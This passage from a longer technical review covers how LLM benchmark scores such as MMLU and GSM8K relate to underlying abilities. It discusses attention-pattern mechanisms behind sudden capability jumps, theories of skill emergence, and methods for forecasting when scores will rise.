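Two models can also have the same overall score because different strengths add up to the same total. MMLU has 3,153 questions in science, technology and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 in other subjects. A model that scores 70% in both parts scores 70% overall, and so does one that scores 56% in STEM and 74% elsewhere. The second model would probably do worse on a new physics test.

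Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, looked for such differences in the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability with a logistic curve similar to Epoch AI's. They then used STEM questions as a rough stand-in for reasoning and the rest as a stand-in for recall. They acknowledged that college biology needs plenty of recall and that formal logic, which MMLU classes as a humanities subject, needs reasoning.

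The two abilities were barely distinct, with an estimated correlation of 0.965. For about five in six models, they differed by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The exceptions included models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which was much stronger in STEM than its other results suggested.

In Paquin and Jain's headline example, 22% of the top 50 models by total score drop out of the top 50 when ranked on STEM questions alone. Most of this happens because a shorter test gives a noisier ranking. With equally small random sets of questions, 14% dropped out on average, and the difference between that and the STEM result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.086). When they grouped random whole subjects instead of random questions, the average was 22.4%, slightly more than for STEM.

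The claim that MMLU mainly measures recall also seems too strong. It relies on nine features of a question's wording, such as the number of names and the apparent number of logical steps. Together, these features explain only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty, while a question's subject explains about 14%.

Differences on individual questions are easier to find. Paquin and Jain found that 43% of MMLU questions were noticeably easier or harder for Mixtral models than for equally able Llama models. For Yi models, the figure was 30%. Most of these differences must cancel out in the total, so one overall score can describe most models well and still poorly predict how they do on a task made up of a few similar questions.

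Differences in training text could produce some of these gaps. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies fell below a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Two developers whose mixtures fell on either side of that share could train models that are similar overall but give opposite results on those facts.

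### Examples in the prompt

In 2023, Lu and colleagues argued that emergent abilities in larger models come from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt. If so, a jump on a task would show that the model had learned to use the examples, not that it had acquired a separate ability for that task.

According to Berti and colleagues, researchers tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without examples in the prompt. The models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the two tested facts about Hinduism, which a model can recall from memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words.

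Many models can follow a written instruction without examples, which looks like a problem for this view. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) studied this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* by training base models further on instructions, producing 90 tuned models. The tuned models' results correlated significantly with the base models' results with examples in the prompt. They conclude that pre-training sets the limits in both cases. But both results depend on what the base model learned in pre-training, so we should expect them to be correlated even if examples and instruction training work in quite different ways.

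Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' findings still apply, because newer models do so well on hard tests. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on GSM8K. Those scores show that the old limits are gone, but not how models from 2023 or earlier got their results. Newer models have also been trained far more on such tasks, and that training may help them in the way that examples in the prompt used to.

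In-context learning doesn't explain every difference between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model five solved examples before each MMLU question, but all the Pythia models scored around chance. Their scores became similar to those of the other model families only after fine-tuning on thousands of practice questions.

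## What changes inside a model when a task score jumps?

In several small models, a score jumps when certain attention heads begin to draw information from the right tokens. For each token, an attention head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on, then combines their information in those proportions and passes it along. The full set of weights for a text is the head's attention pattern.

### Four small tasks in fifty training runs

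Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such changes in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten runs of each size with different random seeds, and 154 checkpoints from each run. They used four tasks:

- copying, where the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token
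- finishing a word that appeared earlier in the text, such as "tion" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- choosing "Mary" in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the shop

Each task was a single prompt. A run passed if its final checkpoint gave the right token the highest probability. The team then searched for the first checkpoint that did so.

All the runs with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to copy, but some of the smaller ones never did. Runs of the same size learned at very different times, and larger models learned earlier on average. In the runs the team plotted, the probability of the right token stayed low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run, so the change took less than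 1% of the run.

The team used single prompts because a model learns different prompts of the same task at slightly different times. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of such prompts could therefore rise gradually even if the score on each prompt jumps, just as the average does for ten tasks whose scores each jump.

### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the attention patterns caused the jump. They took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one just before it, and did the following:

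1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced one head's pattern with the later version. Everything else in the earlier checkpoint stayed the same.
3. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement changed the probability of the right token.
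4. They replaced the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

The last step recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Replacing fewer heads recovered less, so the ability depended on several heads at once. In the copying task, for example, two heads spread their weight almost evenly before the jump. Afterward, one gave most of its weight to the previous token and the other to the token the model should copy. In the Mary-and-John task, one head gave a lot of weight to "John" before the jump and then moved most of it to "Mary".

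This is stronger evidence than a curve showing that attention patterns and a task score changed at the same time. In that case, the patterns might have caused the improvement, or some third change might have caused both. Here the researchers changed only the patterns, and the right answer became much more probable. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already do most of the remaining computation once its heads attended to the right tokens.

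The experiment has limits. The team chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was almost guaranteed, although one large enough to close most of the gap was not. A head's pattern also depends on what earlier layers have computed about the text, so a pattern from the later checkpoint can carry over improvements in those layers. The two checkpoints were consecutive, so the experiment brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint.

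The important heads partly overlapped between prompts. In the 410-million-parameter models, two copying prompts shared an average of 6 of their top 16 heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. In one run they shared only 2. The team suspects that a model learns how to copy separately from when to copy, which would also explain why the jumps come at different times.

### Why the right pattern can take so long to find

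Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also used artificial tasks that do. In one, a small transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on three input bits, always the same three, and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1.

The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply each time the model learned one more output bit. Just before the drop that the team examined, two attention heads concentrated their weight on the right inputs. When the researchers nudged every head towards the correct pattern from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. When each output depended on eight input bits instead of three, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the nudge, but learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

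Longer inputs also lengthened the flat stretch in another task, where each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. When rows had 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With the nudge, the flat stretch lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

These results suggest why larger models often learn sooner. Adding heads consistently improved results on both tasks. The team explains that each head can learn a useful pattern independently, so having more heads makes it more likely that at least one will. Adding layers didn't always help. On the task with random bits, one layer was enough, and models with eight or twelve layers failed.

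All the models in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Nobody has shown that a jump in a current model's score, on a maths benchmark for example, comes from a few attention heads starting to attend to the right tokens.

### Attention to grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar sequence of events in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in blanks using the words on either side. Some of BERT's heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link "nests" to "builds".

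The researchers measured how often the best head for each relation gave its largest weight to the grammatically correct word. They also tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

In all three of their training runs, grammatical attention rose abruptly at about the same step, while the loss fell steeply. BLiMP accuracy turned upward shortly afterwards. Both changes remained clear when the researchers used continuous metrics (the attention weight on the correct word and the relative probability of the correct sentence), and when they plotted the results against measures of how far the parameters had moved instead of training steps.

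Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

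With the penalty applied throughout training, neither the rise in grammatical attention nor the later upturn in BLiMP accuracy clearly appeared. Unlike replacing patterns in a finished checkpoint, this experiment tests whether a model needs the attention patterns to learn the ability. The researchers conclude that it does, at least for complex grammar. That seems a little strong, since the penalised models still scored well above chance and must have learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. With three runs per row, the seven-point gap is also only about twice its standard error.

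Rewarding grammatical attention left accuracy on the BLiMP grammar test unchanged and made the loss much worse. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, grammatical attention didn't correlate with BLiMP accuracy. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of grammatical attention and gains nothing from more. If all 25 models had passed that point, the two wouldn't correlate even though the models needed it.

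Chen and colleagues add that a better network design or training settings might remove such abrupt changes. The attention experiments with artificial tasks partly support this, since nudging the model towards the right pattern made learning smooth.

### A change that accuracy doesn't show

Accuracy can also stay low while a model's way of answering changes. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test where two ways of using a prompt lead to different answers. The prompt gives made-up endings for four words, for example "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four possible combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug".

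The right answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the closest example will answer "wug-or-um". To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention either to the misleading "-um" in the example or to the word "many" in the question. They then measured how much each block changed

m = log(probability of the right form) − log(probability of the copied form)

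If blocking "-um" changes *m* more, the example has more control over the answer. If blocking "many" changes it more, the question does.

They ran this test on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B.

| Change | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| The question gains more control than the example | 336–630 billion |
| Accuracy with four options passes chance | 1.5 trillion (1.8 trillion on a second set of questions) |
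| The model can write the right form without being given options | 3.6 trillion |

The model could copy the new word and recall each ending separately hundreds of billions of training tokens before it could combine them. A graph of accuracy alone would not show these earlier abilities. A model that keeps choosing the copied form scores below chance, so its accuracy must rise back to chance before it looks like progress.

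However, measuring control inside the model may not give much earlier warning than a good continuous metric. By 630 billion tokens, the correct and copied forms already had similar probabilities, so a change in *m* would have been visible long before accuracy changed.

The order varies. Yang and colleagues tested sixteen other series of checkpoints, and only four clearly learned the task. Two, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, met all the criteria for the same order. In SmolLM3-3B, control also shifted from the example to the question before accuracy rose, but the example later regained some influence. In an older OLMo model, control switched back and forth, and the question gained lasting control only after accuracy started rising. When the researchers trained a model directly on the task, the two changes happened together or accuracy rose first.

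In a model with 360 million parameters, the team penalised attention to the misleading ending in ten heads that favoured copying. Those heads almost stopped using the ending, but the model still never wrote the right form. It still had to learn how to combine the endings, so the copying heads hadn't merely been hiding an ability it already had.

### A similar order in different models

If scores jump when models acquire particular mechanisms, different models might acquire them in a similar order. The learning orders that Liu and colleagues recorded fit this idea. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.81, with a range of 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.87 even between Amber, which was trained mainly on ordinary text, and Crystal, which was trained on much more code.

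These figures count a task as learned when a model reaches 80% accuracy. With a threshold of 50%, the average correlation was 0.86. But when the threshold was 50% or 80% of each model's own best score, the average fell to about 0.5, and the correlation for some pairs was below 0.1.

A fixed bar makes more sense here than half of a model's best score, because a model that never gets more than 4% on a task would reach the halfway mark at 2%, which could be one lucky answer. Still, the point at which a task becomes reliably doable is similar across models, while the point at which scores start to rise varies much more, and researchers usually define a threshold by that initial rise.

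In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task reached the required score no earlier than either of its parts. It did so before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. All three involved giving the first letter of something. This may be an artifact of the examples, since the simple task's example uses a whole sentence while the combined tasks use single words.

Some of this order follows from the scoring. As with exact match on long answers, a model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time gets both right only about 72% of the time. It then passes the 80% bar on each part but not on the combination, even if it is learning all three gradually. Exceptions to this order are therefore more surprising, and they suggest that a model doesn't always solve a combined task by doing its parts in turn.

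For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged the model's internal activity at the point where it was about to answer, using only prompts that it got right. Tasks with similar activity had similar learning curves. They could reconstruct the curve for a combined task from the curves of similar tasks, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. This helps to explain why some scores rise together. The method is less useful for a task that a model can't do yet, because there would be no right answers to average. Many of the combined tasks are also closely related, such as translating a word from French and capitalising it, and doing the same from Spanish.

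### Theory one: skills arrive in order of frequency

The model of Michaud and colleagues, in which skills arrive one by one, starting with the most useful, can be put into numbers. Suppose the share of text that needs skill number *k* is

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Once a model has learned the first *n* skills, the loss it could still remove comes from the rest, and adding up their shares gives a total proportional to about n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size *N*, so

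removable loss ∝ N^−α

For training time, assume that a model needs to see a fixed number of examples of each skill. Skill *k* then takes a time proportional to 1/p_k, or k^(α+1). After *T* steps the model has learned about T^(1/(α+1)) skills, so

removable loss ∝ T^−α/(α+1)

With α = 0.6, doubling the model's size removes about 34% of the removable loss, and doubling the training time removes about 23%.

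The theory assumes the power law, but a power law may also arise in other ways. According to *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), learning times follow a power law if a network has to cross barriers whose heights follow an exponential distribution.

Michaud and colleagues assume that skills arrive suddenly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the sudden arrival from a simple model of training. Its output for skill *k* is proportional to the product of two parameters, a and b, which stand for two layers of a network. Training changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. While both are tiny, neither changes much, but as one grows it speeds up the other. The strength of the skill, from 0 to 1, is

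r_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) × e^(−c × p_k × T))

where r₀ is the strength at the start and c depends on the training settings. This is a logistic curve in training time. If r₀ is 0.001, the skill reaches 10% strength when c × p_k × T is 4.7, and 90% when it is 9.1. So the skill spends the first half of that time below 10% and goes through most of its growth in the second half, without any all-or-nothing scoring.

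A skill that is a tenth as common takes ten times as long to reach each of these points. Its rise also lasts ten times as long, but the two curves have the same shape on a logarithmic time axis.

The researchers tested the equation on networks that had to learn five skills. Each input was a label naming the skill, followed by 32 random bits. For each skill, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The researchers fitted one constant to a network learning a single skill, and the equation then predicted quite well when a network would learn each of the five. In a small transformer, the time at which skill *k* appeared also grew as k^(α+1), as the theory predicts.

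The real networks took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because some of their neurons learned more slowly than others. The larger limitation is that the skills were independent by design. Each input required exactly one skill, and learning one did not help the network learn the next.

Evidence from language models is more limited. Michaud and colleagues sorted a model's predictions into skills using its gradients, the changes that each piece of text would make to its parameters. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law. One skill was continuing a numbered list, and Baherwani and colleagues later confirmed that Pythia models learn it abruptly.

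*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper's "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, predicts the same rate for both and seems closer to published results, though it also fails in some ways.

### Theory two: skills need enough connections

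In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) assume that many tasks depend on the same underlying knowledge. They call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve sharply together and the model has just learned a general structure that those tasks all require.

Their theory comes from percolation, the study of how scattered connections join into a network. Here the network connects things to properties, with a link for each pair the training text mentions. For example, the text might say that a man walks, that a man is tall and that a lawyer walks, but never that a lawyer is tall. A path still leads from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "tall", and a model that can follow such paths can infer the missing pair.

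Let there be E things and K properties, and let p be the chance that the text contains any given pair. A thing has links to about pK properties, and each of those has links to about pE things. Going from things to properties and back therefore multiplies the number of things within reach by about p²EK. If this is less than 1, paths soon die out and the links form small islands. If it is more than 1, they keep branching and most of the islands merge. The threshold is

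p = 1/√(EK)

With 90 things and 1,800 properties, there are 162,000 possible pairs, but the islands start to merge when only about 400 pairs, or 0.25%, are linked.

This is a real threshold, unlike the bend in a logistic curve. Above it, though, the largest island grows continuously from zero, in proportion to how far p is above the threshold. The theory therefore predicts a corner in the curve and then a fast rise, not a vertical jump.

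Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words could go together. The models had to write sentences, unscramble sentences, and write sentences that contained given words. They learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. After about 1,000 steps, they abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together. Shortly afterwards, their scores on unscrambling and on using given words jumped.

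Learning which adjectives could describe which things took much longer, and percolation applies here. As predicted, the training needed before the models began to generalise grew with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties required twice as much training.

The ability to unscramble sentences with those adjectives also appeared later, but the delay grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties took eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. The result fits poorly with the idea that tasks jump together, because the gap between the jumps of two tasks that need the same knowledge widens as the language gets bigger.

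### Should several tasks jump together?

If skills are independent and models learn the most common ones first, two tasks should jump together only when they need the same skill or happen to need equally common ones. There would then be no particular overall score at which many tasks jump. The percolation theory allows for such a score, because one piece of general knowledge can make many tasks possible, though some may jump later.

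How soon a model learns a pattern must depend on how hard the pattern is to find as well as how often it is useful. In the attention experiment with 16 output bits, every training example contained all 16, so they were equally common. Models still learned them at different times, and in a different order with each random seed. Larger Pythia models also learned to continue numbered lists sooner than smaller ones, although all were trained on the same text.

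The stable learning order fits either theory. Combined tasks could come late because they depend on their parts, or because examples of them are rare in text. Copying and capital letters are probably common in any large collection of text, while reversed words such as "gninnur" are rare.

In real benchmarks, the best candidate for shared knowledge may be the habit of answering with a letter. A model that learns this habit could rise above chance on many multiple-choice tests at once, even if it had long known some of the answers. That would fit the large effect of practice questions on older models' MMLU scores.

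Changing the training text would distinguish between the two theories better than watching more scores rise. If skills are independent, extra examples of one skill should make scores jump earlier only on tasks that use it. If tasks share a network of knowledge, a few examples that add the right links to that network should make scores jump earlier on many tasks, including some that the new examples never mention. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for shared structures in Pythia's checkpoints, but their tests used only the artificial language.

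## Can a jump be predicted before it happens?

Predicting a jump is hard when every available model scores at chance on a task and the forecaster has to say when a later model will do better. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from extending a curve that has already begun to rise, which is much easier. The paper credits OpenAI with forecasting scores in the easier case from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts from benchmark components fall between the two cases, because some of their weaker models already scored slightly above chance.

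Scores at chance are nearly useless for a forecast. Suppose a task has a threshold in pre-training loss, so that

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is a model's loss, E is the threshold, B is chance level and A is the steepness of the rise. As long as every model's loss is above E, the score is B, whatever A and E are. The scores show only that the threshold is somewhere below the best model's loss. A logistic curve doesn't help either. When van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, fitted one to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score of nearly 100% on AIME problems for the 32-billion-parameter version. The real score was 12%.

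To predict a jump, a forecaster needs something that varies among weak models. Continuous metrics can provide this, and the most predictable is the raw probability of the right answer, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that this probability can rise without any gain in accuracy. Other researchers have looked for variation by fine-tuning the weak models, sorting the questions by difficulty, or giving the models hints.

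### Fine-tuning the weak models

Practice lowers the level at which models start to beat chance, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU. Snell and colleagues turn this into a forecast:

1. Collect checkpoints of a small model, all scoring around chance when they answer from a prompt.
2. Fine-tune separate copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of data from the task, from a few hundred examples up to the full training set.
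3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which the fine-tuned copies begin to beat chance. With more data this happens at a higher loss, and so in weaker models.
4. Fit a curve to these thresholds.
5. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The threshold there is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

The curve is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. (In practice, a computer does steps 3 and 4 together.) With the invented values k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.80, it gives these thresholds:

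| Examples | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at which the task takes off | 2.14 | 2.04 | 1.95 | 1.81 |

If the best available model has a loss of 1.90, a researcher can observe the thresholds for 4,000, 1,000 and 250 examples, but not the one for five. Extending the curve to five examples gives a forecast that models will start to do the task from a prompt once their loss falls to 1.81. Using one example in the prompt instead of five would hardly change this forecast, because the curve is nearly flat at that end. The forecast depends much more on whether the curve keeps its shape between 250 examples and five, where there are no observations.

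To test the method, the team fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. They then compared the forecasts with the thresholds they found after adding the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms).

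| Task | Error (nats) | Lead in compute | Failed repeats, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times | 5 |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times | 2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.003 | 1.9 times | 10 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.064 | 2.3 times | 9 |

The lead is the gap in training compute between the strongest model that the forecast needed and the first model past the threshold. On MMLU, for example, models trained with about 10²² operations were enough to forecast a take-off at about 5 × 10²².

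All four forecasts succeeded, but they were fragile. The team repeated each one 18 times with some of the checkpoints or fine-tuning data left out, and the last column counts the repeats that missed by more than 0.1 nats. Some repeats left out so much that they would be expected to fail, but others suggest that luck played a part. The team drew two random samples of examples for each amount of data. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast was off by 0.035 with one set of samples and by 1.557 with the other. The second forecast's 90% uncertainty range was far from the true threshold, so a forecaster would have had no warning that it was wrong.

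A limit of 0.1 nats is also fairly generous. For Llama 2, the team estimates that lowering the loss by 0.15 would require increasing the model from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. By that estimate, a forecast that just passes the test could be wrong by a factor of two or more in model size.

The GSM8K result was also not quite a forecast from before the jump, because three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were already past the threshold. Snell and colleagues reply that nobody without access to larger models would have noticed a rise, since those checkpoints scored under 3% and always giving the most common answer in the training set would score 2.6%. They add that the forecast works without these checkpoints, but their figures are less clear. Leaving out the last three checkpoints, presumably the same ones, gives an error of 0.110, just over the limit. Leaving out four gives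 0.044, which is within the limit, and the lead of 3.9 times depends on that result.

The team also forecast a jump on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The team predicted that scores would start to rise sharply at about 325 billion parameters for a model trained on the same data, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A different way of calculating the uncertainty widened the range to between 225 and 830 billion. The forecast has never been tested, because no Llama 2 model is that large.

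It isn't clear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. On MMLU, even a very restricted form of fine-tuning moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Putting five solved examples in the prompt instead of none made no difference. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. The method may work less well for AI agents, which must combine many skills, because fine-tuning on one narrow task might not be enough.

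### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) looked for a trend that the flat average hides. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. They rescaled the probabilities of each question's options to add up to one, then measured the squared error on the right option alone instead of accuracy.

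As training compute increased, models got better on the easiest questions, then worse, then better again. On the hardest questions, they got worse and then better. Gains in one group therefore offset losses in the other for much of the range of compute, and the average score hardly changed. It rose sharply once models were improving on both groups.

One of the easy questions asks which of four products comes from cacao seeds. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.37, the 160-million model gave it 0.71, and the 1-billion model gave it only 0.32. Wu and Lo compare this pattern to "double descent", in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows.

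They suggest that, on hard questions, models first learn a tempting shortcut. Their example is a question about where heat *doesn't* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the right option and 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". This is weak support, because the models also gave 0.29 to another wrong option, which makes sense only if they accounted for the "doesn't".

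The sorting may exaggerate the pattern too. Wu and Lo call a question easy if models below the threshold did well on it, and then plot the scores of those same models. Even if every model were guessing, some questions would look easy because the guesses happened to be right. A fairer check would sort the questions using half of the models and plot the scores of the other half. Sorting probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the pattern did not appear on three tasks where scores improve steadily, although models guess less on such tasks.

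Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses three groups of questions instead of ten:

1. Take only the models below the threshold.
2. Fit one curve to their results on the easy questions and another to their results on the hard ones.
3. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
4. Convert the result into accuracy, using the relation between the two measures among the weak models.

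On MMLU, this forecast turned upward just as the real scores did. A logistic curve fitted to the accuracy of the same weak models missed the rise. On a set of arithmetic questions, the logistic curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration in scores.

Wu and Lo object that earlier forecasting methods usually fit their curves to data that include models already past the threshold, so they only have to extend a rise that has already begun, which is easier. The criticism is fair, but their own method isn't fully a forecast either. They set the threshold by hand after seeing where accuracy started to rise, at about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU, and used every model up to that point. A real forecaster wouldn't know how close the best model was to the threshold. When they moved the cut-off earlier, most forecasts kept their shape, but one for MMLU failed.

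The forecast also depends heavily on the type of curve. The method fits a parabola to scores on the hard questions, and once a parabola has bent upward, it rises ever faster. More flexible curves forecast poorly. The tasks tested were already known to jump, so the results don't show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes.

### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues made the task easier instead of training the models on it. They tried three kinds of hint: showing the model the first part of a worked solution, showing it the whole solution with some words hidden, or having it choose each token jointly with a stronger model. The hint level H measures how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test.

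Scores rose smoothly with more help, even for models that scored around zero without any. The team then described the effects of help and scale with a single formula:

accuracy = max(F, b + (a − b) / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the logarithm of training compute, F is a floor near chance, b and a are the bottom and top of the curve, and the βs are fitted constants. The formula adds compute and help (H) in the same sum, so one unit of help has the same effect as increasing compute by β₂/β₁ powers of ten. A small model with hints can therefore stand in for a larger model without them. To forecast the larger model's score, the researchers fit the formula to small models at every hint level, then set H to zero and C to the larger model's compute.

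The best test used Delphi, a series of models trained on the same kind of data using 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, was within 3 percentage points of that score. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

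This forecast was hard to make because, without hints, every Delphi model below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, no better than always giving the most common answer. The forecast also reached much further ahead than the fourfold lead from fine-tuning, though the two studies measured success differently. Across all the model families and the three benchmarks (GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions), the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

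The Delphi result depended on training several copies of each small model with different random seeds. The average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with three seeds for each budget and 10.2 points with one. Most companies train only one small model of each size, so their forecasts would be much worse.

Forecast accuracy also depended on the kind of hint. The 3-point result came from joint decoding with a stronger model that could see the worked solution. Partial solutions helped the smallest Delphi models very little, because those models couldn't use them. Beyond a tenfold increase in compute, forecasts based on solutions with hidden words were far too low, and those based on shortened solutions were far too high. The average of the two did well partly because these errors cancelled.

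The main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero without hints, because the team considered those too easy to predict. But in practice the correct forecast is often that a score will not rise yet, and a method that gives false alarms is not much use. The remaining cases show that the method can predict how high a score will rise, but they provide less evidence about whether it can recognise a task whose score will stay flat.

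All the hints also require a worked solution or a model that can already do the task. The method therefore suits a company that wants to know when the successors to its small models will pass an existing exam, but it is less suitable for abilities that no person or model has yet shown.

### Forecasting the loss instead

If scores on a task jump at a known loss, predicting the next model's loss might be enough to predict the jump. *Small-Scale Experiments* tests how well loss can be predicted from very small models. The researchers fitted a curve to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the pre-training loss of one with 268 million. They did not predict task scores.

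The forecast was accurate, but only after an extensive search for the best training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 settings tried for each combination of model size and amount of data, the loss showed no visible trend. A rough trend appeared with 64 settings, and an accurate forecast took 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. About 8% of the settings tried came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

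Longer forecasts were unreliable even with this much tuning. Curves fitted to different samples of runs agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it, because they implied different values for the lowest loss a model could reach. Combining such a forecast with a loss threshold, as Snell and colleagues did for APPS, would introduce errors from both. The method also assumes that the training text stays the same, which is rarely true from one commercial model to the next.

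### What a given amount of compute can buy

A developer may care less about one model's score than about the best score achievable with a given compute budget. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this best score from thousands of open models that developers had trained further after pre-training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a logistic curve of score against pre-training compute so that 98% of the models scored on or below it. They then checked whether the curves held for models released in the following months.

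On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the share of newer models on or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point error can mean that twice as many new models exceeded the supposed limit as expected, 4% instead of 2%. Over all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

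Zhang and colleagues also compared only models within the same range of compute, so they tested whether the curve stays valid over time, not whether it extends to larger models. It did not stay valid for maths. They estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%.

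The maths score rose sharply with no increase in model size. Better training data and better post-training could both have contributed. An early forecast based only on size would not have predicted the jump.

### How often do the trends fail?

Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) followed a clear linear trend. The tasks all came from one earlier set of experiments, but the finding often makes people pessimistic about all such forecasts. On the other 28 tasks, scores got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or suddenly took off.

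Some of these failures occur because a straight line doesn't fit a task whose scores rise suddenly, though a curve with a threshold might. Others come from the choice of models. In a second set of experiments, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. The trend was clearer in the original experiments, which covered a wider range of losses.

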